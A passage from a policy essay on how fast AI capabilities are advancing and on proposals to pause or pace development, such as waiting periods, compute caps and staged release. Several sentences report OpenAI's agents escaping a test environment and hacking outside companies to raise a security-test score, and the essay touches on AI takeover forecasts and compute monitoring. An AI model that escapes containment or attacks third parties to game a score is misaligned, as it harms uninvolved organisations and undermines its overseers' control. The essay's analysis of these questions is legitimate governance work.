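| March | Leading models at launch | under 1% | – |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Some of the apparent leap in the September scores, reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, came from how the models were tested. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did three times as well once it could keep its reasoning and compress long histories. In one game, it solved all six levels, while no leading model had got past the first in the official setup. The model presumably already had the skill that the earlier test failed to bring out.

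A score can also jump while the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a puzzle takes 20 correct moves in a row, and a model's error rate per move starts at 20 percent and halves every three months. Its chance of solving the puzzle starts at 1 percent and rises to 12, 36, 60 and then 78 percent within a year. The jump in usefulness is real, because the model goes from useless to fairly dependable for anyone who needs the puzzle solved.

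METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides a broader measure. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

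The main public evidence of acceleration is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

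So the stream has probably sped up, but it is less clear whether it is still speeding up. This matters because a society with a fixed capacity to adapt might keep up if the rate doubled once, but not if it kept rising. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. Someone who looked only at public models could see that pattern. The unreleased models do make a one-off jump less likely, but a year of data can't show whether progress has settled at the new pace.

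Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster methods would have to improve for the pace of AI progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If computing power supplied between a third and a half of earlier progress and keeps growing as before, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widened this range to between 2 and 3 times.

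New methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, making discoveries 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much work, the square of the speedup. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra put the current multiple at perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

By this estimate, making researchers' work ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress, and the speedup has to keep growing to hold that pace. Cotra expects it to grow, since better models should speed up research further, and notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If researchers' work accounted for only a third of discovery and experiments for the rest, that work would have to become 8 to 27 times faster, before accounting for discoveries getting harder.

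Even people with unusual access find it hard to tell how fast AI capabilities are advancing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A response that starts only once everyone agrees that a threshold has been crossed may start months late.

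### What slow adoption can smooth out

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that sudden progress in the laboratory need not mean sudden change outside it. As Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, developers have to let a self-driving car or a booking agent fail in real conditions for it to learn from its failures. This takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. Organisations then have to rearrange their work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and work around the new motors.

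If this is right, a sudden leap in capability produces a slow rise in adoption. But slow adoption also removes pauses. If an application takes ten years to spread and a new one appears every year, ten are spreading at any time. Each change is more gradual, which helps a society that needs only a bounded rate of change, but not one that needs pauses.

Adoption may not stay slow, either. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would speed up even if neither company's did. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold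 a year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 6.4-fold in the third. Revenue also measures what customers spend, which can grow much faster than their ways of working change.

Much of the disagreement is about what comes after today's products. In February 2026, Cotra suggested in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that people who expect human-level AI equally soon can still disagree about how quickly it will change the physical world. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and similar technologies. Cotra measures the speed of change by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would then make in each calendar year.

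On the "fast takeoff" view, AI spends some months improving itself while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months or even days. On the "slow takeoff" view, AI can't improve that quickly until it has also automated the physical work of making chips and machines. Physical progress therefore speeds up earlier and more gradually than in a fast takeoff, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Sceptics expect research to speed up modestly or just continue at its present pace.

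Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about adoption bears mostly on the last two views. If the fast view is right, we could not predict what follows from years of slow adoption, just as we cannot predict a critical rate from recovery after small disturbances. Cotra would welcome a slowdown that gave the world "a year or two to absorb" the technology of 2100 before that of 2200 arrived. This supports a pause, but a year or two is very short by the standards of the earlier evidence. American manufacturing areas, for example, had not fully recovered from Chinese competition after nine years.

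### Security flaws that nobody had found

Some of the flaws that Mythos found had gone undetected for nearly two decades. Programmers' mistakes had piled up slowly, but in April 2026 finding them suddenly became much easier. This was a shock even though the software itself was no less safe than it had been in March.

Someone then has to write a fix for each flaw, test it and install it on every affected machine. Suppose a team can fix 50 flaws a month and usually learns of 40. If a model finds 500 more at once, the team can clear only ten of them a month and will need 50 months to finish. If AI tools double the number of flaws the team can fix, it will need a little over eight months. Like the busy safety office, a security team that seems to be coping may have very little room for a surge.

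Rushed patches can also cause failures. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) noted another rise in computer failures in one week of November. One of the explanations offered was that some systems crashed because they had to be patched quickly. Mowshowitz was plainly sceptical of the accompanying assurances that the failures weren't attacks, so this is weak evidence of how often patching goes wrong.

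A finished fix usually stays useful when a better model comes out, because the flaw is closed no matter who looks for it. Security work therefore doesn't usually have to start over with each new model, as the course at the invented region's college did after each job loss. But fixing only some of the flaws protects less than it seems to, since an attacker may need only one of those that remain. Defenders mainly need more capacity and a head start, and new models can keep arriving as long as defenders have both.

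They may not get a head start. On 21 July, fifteen weeks after the Mythos disclosure, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment. Axios reported that the agents had hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a security test. The new capability affected those companies without having been publicly released or adopted. An article in Lawfare makes a related objection to government reviews that focus on deployment, arguing that some of the most serious future risks may come from the models companies use internally.

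### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. The buffer gives defenders a head start because they know what attackers will soon be able to do. It ends because reaching any given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

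If a capability costs C dollars at first, its cost falls tenfold every T years, and an attacker has b dollars to spend, then

buffer = T × log₁₀(C/b)

Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. At that rate, a group with $1 million would have to wait four years to afford a capability that costs $100 million today. If costs fell tenfold every year, it would have to wait only two.

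The buffer for some skills is already much shorter, about three months in one case. In September, GPT-6 Astra had the best score on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, 62.7 percent. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the winner of that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition had scored 72.56 percent with a program that anyone can download and run offline. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, and a program built for puzzle games is not dangerous.

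Other capabilities keep appearing during a buffer, so it is not a pause. With one new threat a year and four-year buffers, defenders always have four projects under way. If AI progress doubles in speed, there may be two new threats a year with two-year buffers. Defenders would still have four projects under way, but would have to finish each one in half the time. This is harmless if extra staff can speed up the work, but not if some step takes three years whatever the budget.

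Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the wide release of a capability, or researchers can forecast it earlier. Earlier forecasts give defenders more time without slowing anything down. But she doubts that buffers would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. A new technique could also suddenly make widely available models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer at all. She doesn't apply the idea to dangers from AI systems themselves, such as agents that escape during a test.

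### A cycle for using the time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what a society must do with such time. The society must identify and assess a risk, find and compare possible responses, then implement the best ones and measure whether they work. The results feed back into the first step. The paper defines *resilience* as a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle.

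The responses can act at three points. A company could respond to AI-written emails that trick employees into giving up passwords by making its staff's contact details harder to find, so that fewer such emails arrive. It could also train employees to recognise the ones that do, and keep some false documents on its servers so that a successful thief learns less. Each measure works without the others, so the company can introduce them one at a time.

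Road safety is an encouraging precedent. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. Society adapted to the car without a pause in its spread. But cars had been killing people for decades by then, and their design changed slowly enough that a seat belt made for one year's models also suited the next year's.

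Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI could create problems faster than society can put solutions in place, and that some of the damage could be permanent. Rapid change seems especially likely to disrupt the last step of their cycle, measuring whether a solution worked. Suppose a school tries a new kind of exam for a year, and its pupils get a much better chatbot after six months. The school can't tell whether a change in cheating came from the exam or the chatbot. Trying the exam in only half of a group of schools would separate the two effects, but the result might not apply to the next chatbot. A pause would help with this kind of measurement even if the rest of the cycle could run without one.

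### More code than people can review

Software developers have been among the first to adopt AI. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed on 4 June that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. But someone still has to review and test each change before users get it.

Suppose a company's developers propose 100 changes a week and its reviewers can check 110. If AI doubles the number of proposals, the company can release at most 110 changes a week, and the review queue grows by 90 a week. After ten weeks, a new proposal waits about eight weeks for review.

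In this example the developers write twice as much code, but users get only 10 percent more, so a jump in programmers' output can lead to only a modest rise for the public. Similarly, researchers at Anthropic work faster, but the need to run experiments limits how much more they achieve.

These bottlenecks smooth out change, but work can become outdated while it waits. By the time a reviewer reaches a proposed change, colleagues may have rewritten the code around it, so its author has to redo part of it. The loss is smaller than at the college, but it grows as the queue lengthens. How long the adjustment takes depends on how quickly the company can train more reviewers. If AI takes over much of the reviewing too, the delay could shrink quickly, and the public would get the extra software over a short period.

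### Call centres

Customer service jobs could disappear more gradually. Suppose chatbots let companies manage with 2 percent fewer call-centre workers each year. If every call centre shrank at that pace, retirements would cover the cuts and nobody would need to be laid off.

But companies might instead close one call centre in fifty each year. The industry would shrink just as slowly, yet everyone at a closed centre would lose their jobs at once, much as AT&T's operators did when an exchange switched to dial.

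Workers who move from a call centre into sales or office jobs can still use some of their experience. But AI can increasingly do parts of those jobs too, so a second wave of automation could affect these workers when they have barely settled in after the first.

Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects job losses to come in two phases. At first, AI takes over particular tasks and people move to the tasks or occupations where they still have an advantage, as in earlier waves of automation. Later, AI agents work without human help in so many fields that too few jobs are left for people to move to. Leicht guesses that about five years will separate the two phases, and warns that people who predicted the second will look wrong during the first. We would expect call-centre employment to fall gradually in the first phase whether or not the second is coming.

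Leicht still favours ordinary help such as wage insurance in the first phase, and wants statistical agencies and AI companies to collect better data on which work AI is taking over. Such data would matter most to people choosing what to retrain for. It could help a former call-centre worker avoid spending two years qualifying for an office job, only to lose it to AI three years later.

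## What do proposals to pace AI assume about adaptation?

Anyone who wants to slow AI has to decide which activity to slow. A limit on training stops companies from creating more capable models. A limit on internal use restricts what a company's own staff may do with a model it has created, such as using it to design the next one. A limit on public release keeps the model from customers. People go on adopting existing models under all three, so a school that is still getting used to last year's chatbot may not experience a pause even when AI developers do.

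Most recent proposals are about *pacing* AI rather than pausing it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes an open letter that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. The letter asked the US government to support international work on tools for setting the pace of automated AI development, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

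Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did ask for that in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment, and he feared that more capable agents with equally bad aims could do catastrophic damage. Pacing, in his sense, means that companies take enough time to work on *alignment*, which is making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. It doesn't mean halting training.

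### Pauses, waits and caps

The best-known call for a single pause came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, in March 2023. In an open letter, it asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to agree on safety rules. It also hoped the pause would give society a chance to adapt. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause for safety research, but less so to a pause for adaptation, because schools already had plenty to adapt to in 2023.

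The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, now wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group says the pause should buy time, show China that the United States is serious, and lead to negotiations over an international slowdown. An earlier version, from Lifland and colleagues, would make companies use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. That would stop them from improving their models, but customers might adopt AI faster because there would be more computing power for sale.

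A required wait between generations of AI models is a series of short pauses. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a legal speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better ones. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will wait only 14 days for now, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Lifland and colleagues had suggested a wait of about nine months.

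These proposals apply the pause view to safety testing by assuming that testers need an uninterrupted period with a model before it starts shaping its successor. How long they need depends on the fault. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would start with a ten-day wait and perhaps raise it to 90 days, because some problems are hard to find quickly, such as those that appear only when many agents work together or during long tasks.

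The public gets little from a wait that applies only inside an AI company. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes that a model be publicly available for at least 90 days before it may help build its successor. He worries that companies will otherwise keep their best models to themselves, so governments and the public will learn what AI can do too late to respond. He also argues that if a company considers a model too dangerous to release, it should not trust that model to build a stronger one.

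In 2023, Cleo Nardo proposed capping growth in the computing power used for the largest training run at 0.2 orders of magnitude, or 58 percent, a year. The cap would have delayed GPT-4 from March 2023 to March 2029. Nardo estimated that an economy needs five to ten years to adjust to something like ChatGPT, because university courses take three to six years and people change jobs every five to ten.

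Nardo's argument is closer to the pause view than the proposal is. If society needs five to ten years to absorb each model before the next one arrives, it needs long gaps between models, and a smoothly rising ceiling does not guarantee them. The estimate also assumes that society must adjust to every model separately. A company that buys its first AI system in 2026 can skip the earlier versions, much as many poor countries adopted mobile phones without first building landlines.

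The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean suggest that companies use at most 15 percent of their computing power to make AI more capable. They also suggest that companies report how they use their computing power, and that auditors check the reports. They estimate that this cap, starting in January 2027, would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year. They think a year is probably too short, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

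A cap on the share of its computing power that a company uses for research cuts research once but doesn't limit its growth. If a company has to reduce that share from 60 to 15 percent while its total computing power quadruples every year, its researchers will have as much computing power after a year as they had before the cap. To hold the pace down for longer, the government would have to keep lowering the share or limit the total.

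Limits on total computing power might slow AI progress in proportion. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In the model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of task length. This holds only if better methods come from experiments that use computing power. If AI could keep improving its own methods without more computing power, the limit would matter much less.

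Other proposals would stop development only when a model fails a test. Amodei wants the law to block the training or use of models that cross a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security. Lifland and colleagues consider having independent assessors enforce a maximum level of risk, such as less than 1 percent existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that limit would still run a risk of about 11 percent over a year. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, instead called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, as reported in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

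When a pause depends on tests, neither its length nor the speed of development is fixed in advance. Someone has to measure whether developers are ready, but none of these proposals includes a measure of society's readiness, so a model could pass every safety test and still put a million people out of work.

*Staged release* makes a model public gradually. OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the full version that November, so researchers could look for misuse in between. Anthropic has recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The pause lengthens the adaptation buffer, which helps the people who must defend against a new capability. But if the company keeps improving its models during the pause, the public faces a larger step when releases resume.

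| Form | Example | What it limits | View of adaptation | Who mainly gets time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pause | 2023 open letter | Training | Pause | Safety researchers and society |
| Single pause | Lifland | Capability research | Pause, then a slow rate | Diplomats and safety researchers |
| Wait between generations | Amodei | Internal use | Pause | Safety researchers |
| Wait with public release | Patel | Internal use | Pause | Safety researchers and society |
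| Rate cap | Nardo | Training | Mostly rate | Society |
| Cap on research | Larsen and Dean | Computing power for research | Rate | Governments and safety researchers |
| Pause after failed tests | Lifland and colleagues | Training and use | Neither | Safety researchers |
| Staged release | Anthropic's release pause | Public release | Mostly rate | Defenders against misuse |

### Why a wait does not cap the rate

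A minimum time between models limits how often change arrives, but not how much arrives each time. If companies must take their steps one after another, then

highest possible rate = largest permitted step / time between steps

Suppose a government measures capability on an index and requires 90 days between models. If each model may score at most 3 points above the last, AI can advance by about 12 points a year, and if the cap is 6 points, by about 24. Without a cap on each gain, the wait doesn't limit the yearly rate. It might even encourage companies to save up improvements for fewer, larger models. As in the fishery example, larger, rarer shocks can cause a collapse when smaller ones with the same yearly total do not.

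Amodei's proposal requires a wait only for models with "significantly greater capabilities", so smaller steps are exempt. If that meant a gain of more than 3 points over the previous model, a company could produce ten models a year that each gained 2 points, and advance by 20 points without waiting. annawang prevents this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. The second 2-point gain would then bring the total to 4 points and trigger a wait.

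Even that rule does not cap the rate of change if waits can overlap. A company that finishes a slightly better model every day could start using each one 60 days later. After the first 60 days, its researchers would again get a better model every day, though each would be 60 days old when they got it.

The wait could also block the *training* of the next model, so that waits could not overlap. annawang considered this but decided against it, because companies would submit fewer versions for testing to avoid the delays, and better methods would accumulate while training was on hold.

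A direct limit on step size avoids some of these problems. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht distinguishes *speed limits*, which allow only so much progress at a time, from resource limits and safety requirements. He thinks lasting pacing would combine all three. But a speed limit depends on a good measure of capability, and changing only the test setup can triple a model's score, as happened with ARC-AGI-3.

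### What a 60-day wait would buy

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock added Amodei's waiting period to the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were this small because research continued with the best model already in use, which was only slightly behind the newest one.

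A much simpler model shows how this works. Let C be the capability of the newest model, and suppose that capability grows in proportion to that of the best model researchers may use, which is W days old:

dC/dt = aC(t − W)

Without a wait, capability grows at the proportional rate a. With one, it settles into a slower rate, g, given by

g = ae^(−gW)

The table assumes that capability would double every 180 days without a wait. The last column shows how much longer AI takes to become 16 times as capable (four doublings).

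| Wait | Doubling time | Delay after four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 days | – |
| 14 days | 189 days | 38 days |
| 60 days | 218 days | 151 days |
| 90 days | 235 days | 219 days |
| 270 days | 322 days | 568 days |

The total delay is longer than the wait because every doubling takes longer, and the lost time adds up. But capability grows exponentially however long the wait is, so a society with a fixed capacity to adapt would still fall behind, only later.

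Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposal would not delay AI that long. In the simple model, delaying the four doublings by a year would require a wait of about 160 days. Amodei's version would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, so the law could in principle produce the delay he wants.

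Forecasts for earlier milestones are similar. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The second delay, which matters more to most workers, is shorter than a school year. Lifland stresses that both estimates are highly uncertain but would still welcome the wait as a start.

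The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks these waits are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. He calls this total optimistic, because it assumes no progress during the waits and as many as six remaining generations. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days supports him, since their model lets research continue during the waits.

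Häggström compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 is no help and that the driver should stop. If there is a cliff, slowing down only postpones the fall unless the driver uses the time to find the edge. But if the fog is steadily clearing, each delay helps. Much of the dispute is therefore about how quickly safety research is improving understanding of the risks. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", while Lifland thinks researchers need many years.

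### Does a pause end in a larger jump?

A common argument against pauses is that chips and ideas accumulate while training is on hold. When the pause ends, companies use what they have saved up, and AI jumps towards the level it would have reached anyway. Researchers call this accumulated potential an *overhang*.

How serious it is depends on how much progress continues out of sight. Suppose AI normally advances by r units a year, and a share f of this progress accumulates during a pause of P years. Then

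jump at the end = frP

lasting delay = (1 − f)P

If everything that drives AI progress keeps accumulating during a one-year pause, AI jumps forward by a full year's progress when the pause ends, and there is no lasting delay. If nothing accumulates, AI resumes where it left off and stays a year behind its old schedule.

Anthropic's recent delay is close to the first case. It postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, but continued its other research. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which implies that about 94 percent of the progress still accumulated during the delay, although Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the delay in capabilities. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems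 in its internal systems, The Straits Times reported.

A pause with a large overhang can leave society less well adjusted than it was before the pause. In the linear model, with conditions moving one unit a year and k at 0.2, the adaptation lag is 5 units. During a one-year pause, it falls to 4.1. If all the missed progress then arrives at once, the lag rises to 5.1, slightly above where it started. If only half accumulates, the lag is 4.6, and society is better adjusted than before. In both cases, people live with a smaller lag during the pause, which is a benefit even if it doesn't last.

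A pause can reduce the overhang by covering research as well as training, so that fewer ideas pile up. The requirement to spend all computing power on customers would do this, though chip factories would keep running. A long pause might also discourage companies from buying chips, since they buy them partly in the hope that better models will earn money. That effect would be weaker if companies were earning more from existing customers.

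Governments could also limit the size of steps after a pause. If a year's progress has built up during the pause, companies might have to introduce it over the following year rather than in one model. Change would then be faster than usual, but still gradual. This would not remove the overhang, but an institution that can manage gradual change would have a better chance of keeping up.

Safety research also accumulates during a pause. A later jump in capability may be acceptable if, by the end of the pause, researchers can detect hidden faults they would have missed at the start. The overhang argument is therefore stronger against a pause in which nobody prepares than against one with a definite programme of work. Even with such a programme, some faults may show up only in the more capable model.

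A wait followed by a cap could also be better than either alone. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo consider caps on computing power for research about as good as, or slightly better than, rules that make companies use older models for research. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because caps slow research immediately and the rules on older models have more lasting benefits.

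### When a pause is worth its cost

Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would lead to many preventable deaths.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed these losses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considered only people already alive, and compared superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In many versions of his model, it is best to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

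The timing follows from a rough calculation. Just under 1 percent of the world's population dies each year. If safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it reduces the chance that AI kills everyone by at least about one percentage point. If a first year of safety research on nearly finished systems cut the risk by five points, a second by two and a third by half a point, the best pause would last two years. The same research might achieve almost nothing ten years earlier, when there would be no such system to study.

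Anyone who also counts future generations should accept a longer pause, because delay would do those generations little harm compared with extinction, which would prevent them from existing. The calculation also leaves out society's need to adapt. A pause just before deployment might be ideal for researchers but too late for teachers who need several years to change what they teach.

It is also hard to know when the critical stage has begun. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano said in November that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. If Christiano is right, even someone who accepts Bostrom's advice to pause late should want to pause now. Someone who expects superintelligence in twenty years could accept the same advice and oppose a pause today.

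Steadier AI development could be nearly as fast as rushing if it avoided setbacks. Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The argument is plausible, but the companies know about their own delays and mostly choose to hurry anyway, perhaps because they worry more about rivals than about their own mistakes.

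### Rivals who keep going

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites AI's benefits, the need to keep authoritarian states from building it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Competition also limits what a company will do alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström rejects this reasoning, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

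A pause by one company does little to help society adapt if others keep releasing models. Even a rule that binds every company can leave the public without a long gap between releases. If three companies must each wait 90 days between releases and they space their releases evenly, the public gets a new model every 30 days. A government that wanted to give schools or courts a pause would have to coordinate the release dates or limit how much the leading models together could advance in a given period.

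The lead matters more between countries. According to Parekh's summary, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Lifland concludes that the many years of slowdown needed to make the risk very small would require an international agreement. If China refused, Lifland thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland and colleagues add that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal from.

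Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, a more durable advantage than a few months' lead in research. A leading American company may have 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese competitor, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. By the same square-root rule, if the Chinese company put 60 percent of its computing power into research and the American company put in 15 percent, the American company's research would still be about 94 percent as fast.

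This advantage could shrink if China pooled the computing power of several companies or if American export controls on chips failed, and Parrack considers both objections. A lead in research would be worthless if the models were stolen, so Parrack counts time to improve security as a benefit of pacing.

Any agreement would need a way to detect cheating. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a required wait before a company uses a model internally requires auditors to know where the company's computing power goes. Otherwise, the company could run the model during the wait on machines that nobody monitors.

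Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America's advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions, but finds Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Anthropic hopes to move competitors towards safer practices by leading the field, though Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

### Building resilience instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and their fellow computer scientist Rishi Bommasani expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace at which society changes. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence will follow. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

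On this view, slow adoption already provides much of the limit that a rate cap would impose, so society should spend its effort on adapting faster. Faster adaptation can substitute for slower change, as extra schooling does in Nelson and Phelps's model, without anyone giving up the benefits of new technology. A country can also repair its software and strengthen its public health system whether or not its rivals agree to slow down.

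Resilience helps less against systems that do damage before anyone adopts them, as OpenAI's escaped agents did. It also takes time to build. If a city needs three years to train enough security staff, hiring them today will not protect it from a model that arrives next year. Leicht argues that slower progress could give defenders and institutions time to react, and so make a drastic government crackdown on AI less likely.
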